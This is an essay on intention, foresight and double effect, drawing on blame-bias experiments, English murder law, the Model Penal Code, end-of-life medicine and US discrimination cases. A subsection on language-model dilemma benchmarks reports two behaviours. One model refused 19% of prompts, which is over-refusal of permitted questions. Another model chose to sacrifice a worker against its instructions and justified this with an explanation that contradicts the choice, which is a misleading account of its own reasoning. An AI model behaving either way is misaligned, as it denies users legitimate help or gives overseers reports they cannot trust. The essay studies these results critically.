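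Suppose jurors must decide whether Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance money, intended to destroy Alice's car. Jurors who think he had a bad reason for the fire will be more inclined to say yes than jurors who sympathise with him over his operation, even if they agree about what he planned and expected. If they say yes, his score under the intention rule rises from 20 to 35. If they also decide that he had a grudge against her, his goal-only score rises too. The finding of intent, which was meant to support a verdict on Bob, is then partly a result of the jurors' opinion of him.

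The doctrine of double effect has the same problem, because it treats intention and proportion as separate conditions. If people infer intent from a lack of proportion, they will tend to judge that an agent who fails the proportion condition also fails the intention condition, so the intention condition adds less than it seems to.

The foresight rule is safer, but moral judgement can also affect findings about what an agent expected. In a 2010 study using the chairman story, the philosophers James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found that when the side effect was harmful, people agreed more strongly that the chairman knew it would happen.

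Prejudice can also influence these findings. Staples, Plaks and Rutar (2024), in *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent*, gave 1,451 people stories in which someone causes a death. They varied separately whether that person was focused on the end and whether he was focused on the means. When he had only one of the two in mind, people judged him more harshly if he belonged to a stigmatised racial or political group. They condemned a less stigmatised person only when he had both in mind. In the study about political groups, they condemned the more stigmatised person even when he had neither in mind. Under an intention rule, an observer like this can demand strong proof of intent against one defendant and accept weak proof against another.

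### Intended harm looks larger

The scores for Bob's fire also depend on someone being able to add up the damage before deciding which parts count. Psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske cast doubt on this in their 2013 paper *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not*. In one experiment, people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had made the bad investment deliberately so that the employees would work harder. The loss of pay was the same in both cases, but people thought it did more damage to the employees and their families when he had caused it deliberately.

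Another experiment measured the exaggeration in dollars. People read about a town short of water, then watched a series of costs appear quickly on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. The true total was $2,862, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. People who thought a drought had caused the shortage estimated $2,753, while those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose estimated $5,120.

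Offering people money for accuracy did not remove the bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* explains that giving them a separate space for punitive damages did not remove it either. They still inflated the compensatory damages, which should have been the sum of the numbers they had just seen. Ames and Fiske attribute the exaggeration to a motivation to blame, which statistically accounted for all of it. Researchers had usually inferred that motivation from how blameworthy people said the agent was, so *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* introduced more direct ways of measuring it.

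The estimate for the deliberate shortage was 79% above the true figure. That number comes from one story and 55 people, so it may not apply elsewhere. But if people inflated Bob's intended harm by as much, the insurer's loss of 20 units would look like about 36, and his score under the foresight rule would rise from 35 to about 51. If he had acted out of a grudge against Alice instead, the harm to her car would be the intended harm, and his score would be about 47, even though the foresight rule was supposed to give the same score whatever his motive.

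Receipts would prevent a $2,000 error, so the bias probably matters more for harms that can't be measured in money, though for some of these it is hard to say what the correct figure would be. In an experiment in *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, people rated the harm at 4.49 on average when the person responsible had negative intentions, 2.32 when the intentions were positive, and 2.99 when the intentions were not described. Hostility may itself be part of the injury when someone mocks a culture, so the higher rating is not obviously a mistake. Black participants saw more harm than White participants overall, and the effect of intent differed between the two groups.

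Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated harms on a nine-point scale. The researchers matched the range of harms in the accidental and intentional stories, yet all three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe. The judges and attorneys rated the accidental harms lower than the lay people did but gave the intentional harms about the same ratings, so if anything, their ratings depended more on intent.

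### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The chairman experiments test whether people call a side effect intentional. Other experiments test whether people think it worse to cause a harm as a means than as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect implies. Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies of this question, with 24,058 participants. They included only studies in which participants judged what someone should do, and left out judgements of blame.

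People judged harm more severely when it was a means than when it was a side effect. In studies where different people rated each kind of case, the average gap was 0.87 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread). The corresponding figure was 0.57 in studies where the same people rated both kinds. In studies that asked people to choose between categories, such as permissible or impermissible, the odds of a favourable answer were about five times as high when the harm was a side effect.

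Much of this gap depended on physical contact. In many studies the agent who uses someone as a means also pushes or bumps them, as in the footbridge case, while the agent who causes harm as a side effect only moves a switch. Feltz and May therefore analysed the studies without contact separately, and the gap fell from 0.99 to 0.41 where different people rated each case, and from 0.71 to 0.24 where the same people rated both. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.41 runs from 0.02 to 0.80, so it barely excludes zero.

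The loop case removes the contact, because a lever sends the trolley towards a man whose body will stop it. In its companion, "Man-in-Front", there is a boulder behind him that would stop the trolley anyway, so his death is only a side effect. Feltz and May list four studies of this pair, with the share of people who thought it permissible to kill the one:

| Study | Loop (means) | Man-in-Front (side effect) |
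|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
| May | 77% | 77% |

By comparison, approval falls from about 85% in the ordinary switch case to 12% in the footbridge case. This makes it less surprising that Di Nucci did not find a difference in how people judge the two bomber pilots, since neither pilot touches anyone.

The side-effect effect might explain the small gap in the loop pair. If people see any bad side effect as intentional, the boulder should not change their judgment. Feltz and May doubt this explanation because people would then have condemned both acts, but most people approved of both in the studies that found no difference. In some trolley experiments, people also judged harm caused as a side effect to be less intentional than harm used as a means.

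The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks that means, action and personal force work together to set off a single mental alarm about violence. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that varied intent and force separately and found that people objected most when both were present. But violence can't be the whole explanation if people also distinguish means from side effects when nobody gets hurt. Feltz and May describe a bleach spill that threatens five rare books. Diverting the bleach may seem acceptable even if it ruins one other book, but many people object more to using somebody's beloved book to divert it.

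Feltz and May also consider whether physical contact only helps people notice that someone is being used, without itself being a reason to judge the act worse. Their data fit this idea but don't establish it. The safest conclusion is that most people care somewhat about the distinction itself, and much more about the combination of using someone and physically touching them. Defenders of double effect who appeal to common intuitions about the footbridge case have been relying partly on people's reaction to the push.

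Six publications that Feltz and May cite also found the difference between means and side effects outside Western countries. Four of them contributed only comparisons that involved physical contact, so those four do not show that the distinction matters by itself in other cultures.

*Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review, reports that people in different cultures blame intentional violations more than unintentional ones, even when the unintentional act has severe consequences. They may also blame someone for harm that the person should have foreseen, which is closer to the foreseeability rule than to the intention rule.

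The weight people give to intent also depends on the kind of wrong. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) revisits four experiments in which Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe compared harmful acts with "impure" ones. People judged poisoning a colleague's coffee much less wrong when it was accidental than when it was deliberate, but judged washing one's mouth out with urine only slightly less wrong when it was accidental.

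### Language models on the lever and the footbridge

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave five classic dilemmas to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven chose to pull the lever, while Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose. On the footbridge, six of those seven rejected pushing the man, and only Gemini favoured it. These results cover models available in 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

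*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of ten small and medium-sized models, including Gemma 4 26B and GPT-OSS 20B, on 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and personal conflicts. It presented each dilemma both without moral guidance and with a ranked list of priorities. All ten models pulled the trolley lever in over 90% of runs. When they had to push someone instead, nine of the ten chose inaction in over half of the runs, even under instructions that put minimising human harm first. They also resisted throwing a person out of an overcrowded lifeboat and killing a healthy patient for organs. The benchmark counts a refusal to answer as inaction. This matters little for most of the models, but GPT-OSS 20B refused 19% of all prompts.

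Neither study separates the effect of harm intended as a means from the effect of physical contact. A model that rejected only contact would give the same answers as one that rejected only using people. The lifeboat case is slightly better evidence. The people in the boat need it to be lighter and would be just as safe if the person thrown overboard swam ashore, so on a strict reading the death is a side effect. The models' answers still tended to oppose throwing the person overboard, which suggests that contact or direct violence affects those answers. But people who use a looser test, which counts a harm as intended if it is closely tied to what was intended, would call this death intended too.

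A better test would include the loop case and Man-in-Front, which use the same lever but differ in whether the man's body is needed to stop the trolley. It would also include a case of physical contact in which the victim isn't used as a means, such as a bystander who knocks someone off a narrow bridge while running to reach the switch. New stories would be better, because the models in the 2025 study readily recognised the trolley problem, and Singh and colleagues warn that such cases may have been in their models' training data.

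Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on a wider range of dilemmas, built from 302 basic scenarios. They added details such as the benefits of breaking a moral rule, the suffering it would relieve, or a family tie to the people affected. Most of these details made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking act. On average, the models responded most to the stated benefits, while the 132 people in a comparison survey responded most to family ties. Because the details changed the reasons for acting but not whether the harm was a means, the results bear more on the idea that justification shapes moral judgement than on the distinction between means and side effects. Sauter and Schirmer also did not ask the models whether the harm was intentional, which is the question Knobe asked people about the chairman.

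The models' explanations do not establish what drove their choices either. The reasons Neuman and colleagues recorded for not pushing the man included three different objections. GPT-5 objected to the intent ("direct intentional killing"), Claude to using a person as an instrument, and Meta's model to actively killing. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. They found that the reasons depended on when models were asked for them, with models appealing more to duties when they reasoned before choosing and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards.

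A model's explanation can contradict the choice it is meant to support. In one of Singh and colleagues' dilemmas, Command-R 7B was instructed to prioritise minimising harm to humans, but chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. Its explanation was that minimising harm to humans came first, and that the robots could help to rescue people in future.

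## English criminal law on purpose, foresight and motive

English juries have to decide what defendants intended, though experiments suggest that people find it hard to judge intention neutrally. Courts normally treat motive, the reason someone pursues a purpose, as irrelevant to guilt. Someone who robs a bank to pay for an operation is as guilty of robbery as someone who does it to buy a yacht. So English law mostly rejects the goal-only rule, but in one wartime case the court seemed to decide what a man had intended by looking at his good final goal.

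### The broadcaster and the airfield

The defendant in *R v Steane* (1947), a British actor working in Germany when the war began, read the news on German radio. Prosecutors charged him with doing acts likely to assist the enemy, with intent to assist the enemy. He said that the Germans had beaten him and threatened to send his wife and children to a concentration camp. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed his conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, held that jurors could not presume a guilty intent if the broadcasts were equally consistent with an innocent one, such as wanting to save his family. He compared Steane to British prisoners whom the Japanese forced to work on the Burma road. Their work helped the enemy, but he thought no jury would find that they intended to help.

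Textbooks regularly cite Steane's case on the difference between motive and intention. But Rubin (2003), in *New Light on Steane's Case*, argues that evidence from MI5 and elsewhere gives serious reason to doubt Steane's credibility and suggests his wartime loyalty was at least ambiguous. If he was lying about the threats, he may have wanted to help Germany, and the broadcasts would have sounded the same either way.

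Fifteen years later, a good cause did not help the defendants in *Chandler v DPP* (1962, reported in 1964), six campaigners for nuclear disarmament. They had planned to occupy an air base at Wethersfield in Essex and stop aircraft taking off for about six hours. A jury convicted them of conspiring to enter a prohibited place "for any purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State". The trial judge had refused to hear evidence that giving up nuclear weapons would benefit the country, or that the campaigners honestly believed it would. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the convictions.

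The judges agreed on the result but not on what "purpose" meant. Lord Reid said that a person can have two purposes at once and that the statute covered any of them. Lord Radcliffe thought that disarmament was only the campaigners' motive and that their direct purpose was obstruction. Lord Devlin took the broadest view, counting as a purpose every result that a person knows will probably follow, whether or not they want it. Otherwise, he said, a spy could go free by persuading the jury that his purpose was to make money and that he was indifferent to everything else. A rule that judges only final goals would allow the same defence.

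Counsel tested these definitions with the example of a man who runs onto an airfield to stop a plane because he knows there is a time bomb on board. Lord Radcliffe would have acquitted him, because the man's direct purpose is to prevent a disaster and the obstruction is "merely a means of securing that end". But Lord Radcliffe had just said that the campaigners meant to use their obstruction as an instrument of their campaign. Their obstruction was therefore also a means, so his distinction doesn't separate the two cases.

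Lord Devlin argued that if someone who blocks a runway may say that he was only chasing a criminal, someone else may say that he was only saving the State from harm. He preferred to ask whether the obstruction, with all the consequences one could reasonably expect, would damage the State's interests. This test allows for the time bomb example without denying that the man had a purpose to obstruct. It did not help the campaigners, because Lord Devlin took the State's interests to be those of its existing defence policy, however unwise that policy might be.

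One can reconcile *Steane* with *Chandler* by separating means from side effects. The campaigners in *Chandler* needed the airfield to stop working. Steane needed to satisfy his captors, but he did not need the broadcasts to help Germany. If nobody in Britain had listened, his family would have been just as safe. On this reading, both courts applied the intention rule, and Steane won because the help he gave was a side effect, not because his goal was admirable.

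Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, gives some support to this reading. He distinguishes intended results, which a person acts to bring about, from results brought about intentionally, which can include foreseen side effects. He suggests that a crime such as acting "with intent to assist the enemy" would, in ordinary language, require an intended result, but adds that ordinary language can't determine what the law should require.

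Under the same interpretation, a court would also have to acquit a volunteer who read the same scripts for a salary and didn't care who won the war. It is hard to believe that Lord Goddard would have let him off. Steane's reason for broadcasting seems to have mattered, and the natural way to take account of it is through the defence of duress, which Lord Goddard thought he did not need to consider. Duff says that a captive who betrays secrets under torture intends to give the enemy the information, but that the pressure may excuse him. If Steane's story was true, that describes his position better than saying that he did not intend to help.

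### Murder from Smith to Woollin

Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. The hard cases are those where the defendant wanted neither. In the House of Lords decision *R v Woollin* (1998), Lord Steyn reviewed nearly forty years of attempts to deal with them.

In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a man trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and killed him. The House of Lords held that Smith was guilty of murder if he foresaw death or serious injury as likely, and that the law would deem him to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would. This applied a foreseeability test to the most serious crime in English law. After severe criticism, Parliament reversed the rule in 1967, and since then juries have had to decide what was actually in the defendant's mind.

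In *Hyam* (1975), a woman set fire to the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. She said she had only wanted to frighten the woman away. The judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The Lords upheld the conviction by three to two. The three in the majority all used versions of the foresight rule but disagreed on how likely the harm must seem. Their tests were high probability, probability and "a serious risk".

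*Moloney* (1985) narrowed the law. A man had shot his stepfather dead in a contest to see who could load and fire a shotgun faster. Lord Bridge said that foresight could establish intention only if the probability the defendant foresaw was "little short of overwhelming". But he also suggested that juries ask whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act, without mentioning probability. In *Hancock and Shankland*, a year later, two striking miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge towards a taxi taking another miner to work, and killed the driver. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the miner. The jury followed Lord Bridge's questions and convicted them of murder, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions and the House of Lords agreed that the questions were misleading.

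The Court of Appeal then tried again in *Nedrick* (1986). The defendant had poured paraffin through the front door of a house and lit it, and a child died. Lord Steyn called the facts "remarkably similar" to those of *Hyam*, yet this time the conviction became one for manslaughter. Lord Lane's model direction introduced the virtual certainty test. It has two parts:

- Death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of what the defendant did, barring some unforeseen intervention.
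- The defendant appreciated that this was so.

A jury may find the intention for murder on the basis of foresight only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's act, and that the defendant knew this. The test is for cases in which the defendant may not have wanted that result. Someone who shoots at a distant enemy in order to kill him intends to kill him, even if he expects to miss.

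Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously hurt the baby. According to the House of Lords judgment, the trial judge first used Lord Lane's test, but after an overnight adjournment told the jury that awareness of a "substantial risk" was enough. The Lords held that this second direction blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

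The test puts English murder law between the intention rule and the foresight rule. Applied to property, it would mean that Bob intended to destroy Alice's car if he was virtually certain that the fire would reach it, but not if he only thought it likely. He would score 35 in the first case and 20 in the second.

Lord Steyn accepted that a terrorist who plants a bomb and kills a member of the bomb disposal team might not be a murderer, because he may not have foreseen that death as a virtual certainty. He thought this tolerable because a judge can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter. Duff discusses a similar terrorist, who gives a warning because she wants to avoid killing anyone if possible. He thinks that whether she kills intentionally depends partly on whether her precautions were adequate and how unjustified the bombing was. A jury following Duff would therefore have to evaluate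 her conduct before deciding whether she killed intentionally.

### The bomb on the aircraft

Lawyers use the term "oblique intention" for intention based on this kind of certainty. The term comes from Bentham, who used it more widely. He applied it even to Tyrrel's risky shot at the stag, which would be recklessness under the modern test.

The usual modern example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. He directly intends to destroy the cargo. He gains nothing from the deaths of the passengers and crew, and would collect the same money if they all parachuted to safety. Under a strict intention rule, he would intend the loss of the cargo but none of the deaths. Oblique intention avoids this absurd result, because he knows that if the bomb goes off in mid-air, the people on board are virtually certain to die.

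But suppose the bomber knows that his timer works only half the time. Death is then not a virtual certainty when he plants the bomb, and a known fault in the timer is hardly an "unforeseen intervention". On a literal reading of the test, he would not be guilty of murder even if the bomb worked. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a definition that avoids this result. Under that definition, the question is whether the person knows that the result would occur in the ordinary course of events if he succeeded in his purpose. The bomber succeeds only if the plane blows up, and he knows that people would then die. The definition gives the right answer because it assumes that the plan succeeds and treats the chance of failure as a separate matter.

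A single real bombing involved both kinds of intention. In 1955 Jack Gilbert Graham put a bomb in his mother's suitcase before she flew from Denver, and he insured her life at the airport. The explosion killed all 44 people on board. His mother's death was a means to the insurance money, but the other 43 deaths did not help him get it. Prosecutors tried him only for murdering his mother, and a jury convicted him.

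### Whether foresight is intention or evidence of it

*Woollin* left unclear whether a jury that is sure of both parts of the test must find intention. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which sounds like a definition, but the direction he approved only tells jurors when they are *not* entitled to find intention. He also changed Lord Lane's word "infer" to "find". Jurors infer one fact from another, so the change made foresight look less like evidence of intention and more like a form of it.

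The earlier cases also supported both views. According to an article about *Woollin*, *Moloney* held that foresight is only evidence of intention, except when a result is foreseen as a "moral certainty". Lord Bridge's example was a man who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. The man plainly intends to go there, however little he wants to.

In 2003, the Court of Appeal considered whether foreseeing a virtually certain death amounts to intending it or is only evidence of intent. LCCSA's *R v (1) Darren John Matthews (2) Brian Dean Alleyne* (2003), a summary from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, describes how a group of young men robbed a man outside a club, later forced him into their car and threw him off a bridge into a wide river. He could not swim, and one of the group testified that the victim had told them so. The trial judge treated awareness that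 death was virtually certain as enough to prove intent. The Court of Appeal said this was a misdirection, because the law had not yet reached a definition of that kind, but it upheld the convictions. It could not see how a jury could fail to find that the men intended his death if they knew he was virtually certain to drown and had no intention of saving him. It added that there was "very little to choose" between a rule of evidence and a rule of law here.

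That seems right about these defendants, but whether foresight is intention or only evidence of it matters for people with better reasons. A father might drop his child from the top floor of a burning building, certain that the fall will cause serious injury but hoping that the child will live. If foresight is intention, he intends serious injury and needs a defence if the child dies. If it is only evidence, a jury can accept that he knew the child would be seriously injured and still decline to find that he intended it.

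The Court of Appeal decided a real case of this kind in 2000, when surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins. The operation would give one twin, Jodie, a good chance of life and would certainly kill the other, Mary. Without it, both would die. Two of the three judges thought the surgeons would intend Mary's death in the *Woollin* sense, though nobody wanted it, and the third thought they would not. All three allowed the operation.

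Treating foresight only as evidence of intention lets jurors be merciful without saying why. The experiments on blame and stigma suggest they may do so unevenly, helping defendants they sympathise with and convicting others on the same facts. It would be better to treat foresight of a virtual certainty as intention, and to argue openly about whether necessity or duress covers the father, the surgeons or Steane.

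### Purpose and knowledge in the Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures. The Code avoids some of these arguments by giving purpose and knowledge separate names. The damage from Bob's fire can illustrate the Code's four levels of fault.

| Level of fault | What it means for a result | Harm from Bob's fire |
|---|---|---|
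| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | The insurer's loss, if it is part of his means |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Alice's car, if he was sure the fire would reach it |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Alice's car, if he thought the fire would probably reach it |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | The neighbour's injury, if missing the risk was a gross failure of care |

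Under the Code, either purpose or knowledge is enough for murder, so a court can convict the cargo bomber without claiming that he aimed at the deaths. Recklessness is also enough if it shows extreme indifference to human life, which would probably cover the fire in *Hyam*. But an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or helping the crime. The US Supreme Court said in *United States v. Bailey* (1980) that the difference between purpose and knowledge is unimportant for most crimes but matters for treason.

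These categories help explain how *Steane* and *Woollin* could both be right. A legislature could require purpose for assisting the enemy and accept knowledge for murder. English judges have had to use the word "intent" for both, although Lord Steyn accepted that it need not mean the same thing in every crime. The Code does not solve the closeness problem, since someone must still decide whether the insurer's loss was part of Bob's conscious object.

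The Bahamas uses a much broader definition. Under its Penal Code, a person who acts voluntarily intends any event that he believes the act will probably cause. If a careful observer would have seen that result as probable, the law presumes that the person intended it unless something shows that he believed otherwise. In *James Miller v The King* (2023), the Privy Council found this approach unnecessarily complex. A bank robber had fired a shotgun at a police car and hit an officer in the head. The judges thought the jury needed only a simple direction to ask whether he meant to kill her. It could infer the answer from the evidence, including that he had gone to the bank with a loaded shotgun and a bulletproof vest.

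### Reading a doctor's intention from the drug

The choice of equipment can reveal even more in medicine, because most drugs have a known use. In 1957 an Eastbourne doctor, John Bodkin Adams, stood trial for murdering an elderly patient with heroin and morphine. The judge, Patrick Devlin, who later sat in *Chandler*, told the jury that cutting a life short by weeks was as much murder as cutting it short by years. But he said a doctor could do whatever was proper and necessary to relieve pain, "even if the measures he takes may incidentally shorten life". The jury acquitted Adams.

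Lawyers often treat Devlin's direction to the jury in *Adams* as the doctrine of double effect in English law. The direction is hard to reconcile with his later statement that a person's purposes include any result he knows will probably follow. In *Adams*, Devlin relied partly on causation, saying that people of common sense would call the illness, not the doctor's treatment, the cause of death.

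Morphine is ambiguous evidence of a doctor's purpose because it relieves pain but an overdose can kill. In 1991 Nigel Cox, a hospital consultant in Winchester, injected a patient with potassium chloride, which left no such ambiguity because it can stop the heart but has no pain-relieving use. The patient, Lillian Boyes, was dying in terrible pain from rheumatoid arthritis and had asked him to end her life. In 1992 a jury convicted him of attempted murder, the charge prosecutors had chosen because her cremation made it impossible to prove the cause of death. The judge gave him a suspended sentence.

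Cox had the same final goal as any doctor who gives morphine to a dying patient, so a goal-only rule would treat them alike. But his injection could end Boyes's pain only by ending her life. His plan would have failed if she had survived, whereas a doctor who gives morphine has succeeded if the patient survives and stops hurting.

This is unusually good evidence of intention, but it is available only when a doctor chooses a drug like potassium chloride. A doctor who wants to kill a patient can instead give far too much morphine and say it was for the pain. An investigator then has to look at the dose, how quickly the doctor raised it, and whether the patient was still in pain.

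The US Supreme Court relied on the distinction in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), which unanimously upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide. Doctors had argued that the state was inconsistent because it let patients refuse life-saving treatment and receive drugs that might hasten death. Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied that a doctor who gives aggressive pain relief may intend only to ease pain, whereas one who assists a suicide must intend "primarily that the patient be made dead". Rehnquist's claim about assisted suicide is too strong, because some patients who ask for lethal drugs never take them, and a doctor might prescribe them mainly to give a patient the comfort of having the choice.

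The doctors had also pointed to terminal sedation, in which a doctor makes a dying patient unconscious and then withholds food and water. The Court answered that a state may allow palliative care that has the "foreseen but unintended" effect of hastening death. This describes the sedation well enough, since unconsciousness relieves the suffering. It describes withholding food and water less well, as the legal scholar David Orentlicher objected soon afterwards, because withholding them does nothing more for the pain of someone already unconscious. Withholding them may still be permissible if the patient has refused them, or if they would be useless or harmful so close to death, but those reasons do not depend on what the doctor intends.

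Pain relief that kills is also less common than the legal arguments suggest. In 2006 Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported on 725 American hospice patients who took opioids. Opioid dose and the other factors in their model together explained less than 10% of the variation in how long the patients survived. A 2003 review by Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns found no good evidence that opioids or sedatives hasten death when doctors adjust the dose to the patient's symptoms. In Italy, Marco Maltoni and colleagues compared 267 hospice patients who received palliative sedation with 251 similar patients who did not. Median survival was 12 days with sedation and 9 without.

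None of these were randomised trials, and sicker patients may need more of the drugs, so small effects in either direction could go unnoticed. A large dose of opioids can kill someone who is not used to them. But a doctor who gives morphine in proper doses usually does not foresee death as even probable, let alone virtually certain. She therefore lacks the intention required for murder under *Woollin*, and rarely needs to rely on the doctrine of double effect.

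### Proposals to divide murder in two

Differences in intent matter even among murderers. Someone who stabs a victim in the hand, intending serious injury, commits murder if the victim dies, even though the death was neither the goal nor a means. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) proposes that killing with intent to kill should be first-degree murder, with a mandatory life sentence. Killing with intent to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, and the judge could choose a shorter sentence. Verdicts would also show which of the two intentions the jury found, which they currently do not.

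The prosecution never alleged that Woollin intended to kill, so on its case he could have been guilty of second-degree murder at most. The men who threw their victim off the bridge would probably be charged with first-degree murder. A jury might find it harder to decide which degree applies to an arsonist who knew that people were asleep upstairs.

The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) describes a similar scheme that the Commission proposed in 2006 and the Government did not adopt. Under that scheme, killers who intended only serious injury would also have been guilty of first degree murder if they knew there was a serious risk of death. Catherine Elliott and Claire de Than called it a "blunt instrument", because grading killings by the defendant's state of mind alone would stop the jury from considering motive and the victim's vulnerability. Jeremy Horder, the commissioner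 for criminal law in 2006, later worried that more possible verdicts would mean more jury disagreement.

Elliott and de Than's objection still applies. In *Law of homicide* (2026), the Law Commission provisionally sees no case for a separate offence of "mercy" killing. Someone who kills a dying spouse out of compassion would therefore commit first-degree murder unless a partial defence, such as diminished responsibility, applied. Consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in 2028.

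## Laws on discrimination and manipulation that ask for purpose or effect

A murder trial usually depends on what one person intended. In a discrimination case, the defendant is often an employer, a town or a legislature, and the people who voted for a rule may have had different reasons for it. American law deals with this through two tests. Under a purpose test, the person complaining must prove that the decision-maker acted at least partly to disadvantage a group. Under an effect test, which lawyers call disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a group can be unlawful whatever anyone intended. In 2025 and 2026, the federal government removed the effect test from many of its regulations. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a ban on manipulation that covers effects as well as aims.

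### Griggs and unequal effects

Until July 1965 the Duke Power Company let Black employees at its Dan River power station in North Carolina work only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the all-white departments. The company then dropped this restriction but required a high school diploma for transfers out of the labour department. New employees needed a diploma and had to pass two aptitude tests to start in any other department. The company introduced the tests on 2 July 1965, the day that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination, took effect.

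The Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) gives figures for the likely results. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two at issue in *Griggs*, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

The lower courts found that Duke Power had not adopted the requirements to keep Black workers out. Chief Justice Warren Burger did not dispute this, and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But he held that Congress had directed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could keep a requirement that disproportionately excluded Black workers only by showing that it was related to the job. Duke Power could not show this. White employees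 hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without diplomas, and the company had never properly studied whether the requirements predicted good work.

This legal test differs from the foreseeability rule. Burger did not ask whether Duke Power should have expected the unequal results, although the company easily could have. Conversely, employers who prove that an employment test measures ability to do the job may keep using it, even if they know that it excludes more Black applicants.

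The effect test also meant that the court did not have to decide what the company had intended. The company introduced new tests on the day it had to stop excluding Black workers. That timing looked suspicious, and a court that had to decide on purpose alone might have spent a long time arguing about it.

### Evidence of purpose in Arlington Heights

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to apply the same test to constitutional claims. It held that a neutral law does not deny people equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. The challenger must also trace the burden to a discriminatory purpose.

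The U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977) explained how to look for a discriminatory purpose. A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The village refused to rezone the site, which was reserved for single-family houses. Justice Lewis Powell listed several kinds of evidence, without claiming the list was complete, and applied them to the village's refusal.

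| Kind of evidence | What the Court found in Arlington Heights |
|---|---|
| Unequal effect | Minorities were 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the homes |
| Historical background | The village had zoned the land around the site for single-family houses since its first zoning map in 1959 |
| Sequence of events | Nothing suspicious, such as a sudden change of zoning after the village heard of the plan |
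| Departures from normal procedure | The village held extra hearings, partly to help the developer. It never asked its own planner for an opinion, but nobody showed that it usually did |
| Departures from normal criteria | The village had long allowed flats mainly as a buffer beside shops or factories, and had applied that policy fairly consistently |
| Statements by decision-makers | The minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning, and a board member's testimony revealed nothing improper |

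The developer lost because its only evidence of a racial purpose was the unequal effect. Powell said that effects alone prove purpose only in rare cases, when a pattern is so stark that nothing but race could explain it.

The developer had to show that a discriminatory purpose was "a motivating factor" in the village's decision, but not that it was the only or main one. If the developer had shown this, the village could still have won by proving that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. This test avoids one difficulty of a goal-only rule, because the court does not have to decide which of several purposes was the real one.

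The trial court had found that the village wanted to protect property values and its zoning plan. A village can still pursue such a goal by racial means. If the board had refused the homes because it thought white buyers would pay less to live near Black tenants, keeping Black tenants out would have been its way of protecting prices. The opponents officially argued instead that neighbours had bought their houses relying on the existing zoning, and that changing it would lower the houses' value whoever moved in.

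### Feeney and the difference between "because of" and "in spite of"

Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts from 1963 to 1975 and kept trying for better jobs. In 1971 she got the second-highest score in an examination for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. Two years later she came third in another examination, and the state placed her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. State law ranked every veteran who passed above every non-veteran, and veterans kept this preference for life. The rule applied to about 60% of public jobs in the state.

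Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, largely because the armed forces had never drafted women and had limited how many could enlist. Between 1963 and 1973, 54% of the men Massachusetts appointed to permanent posts in this part of its civil service were veterans, compared with 1.8% of the women. Title VII exempts laws that favour veterans, so Feeney could not use the effect test from *Griggs* and had to prove a discriminatory purpose under the Constitution.

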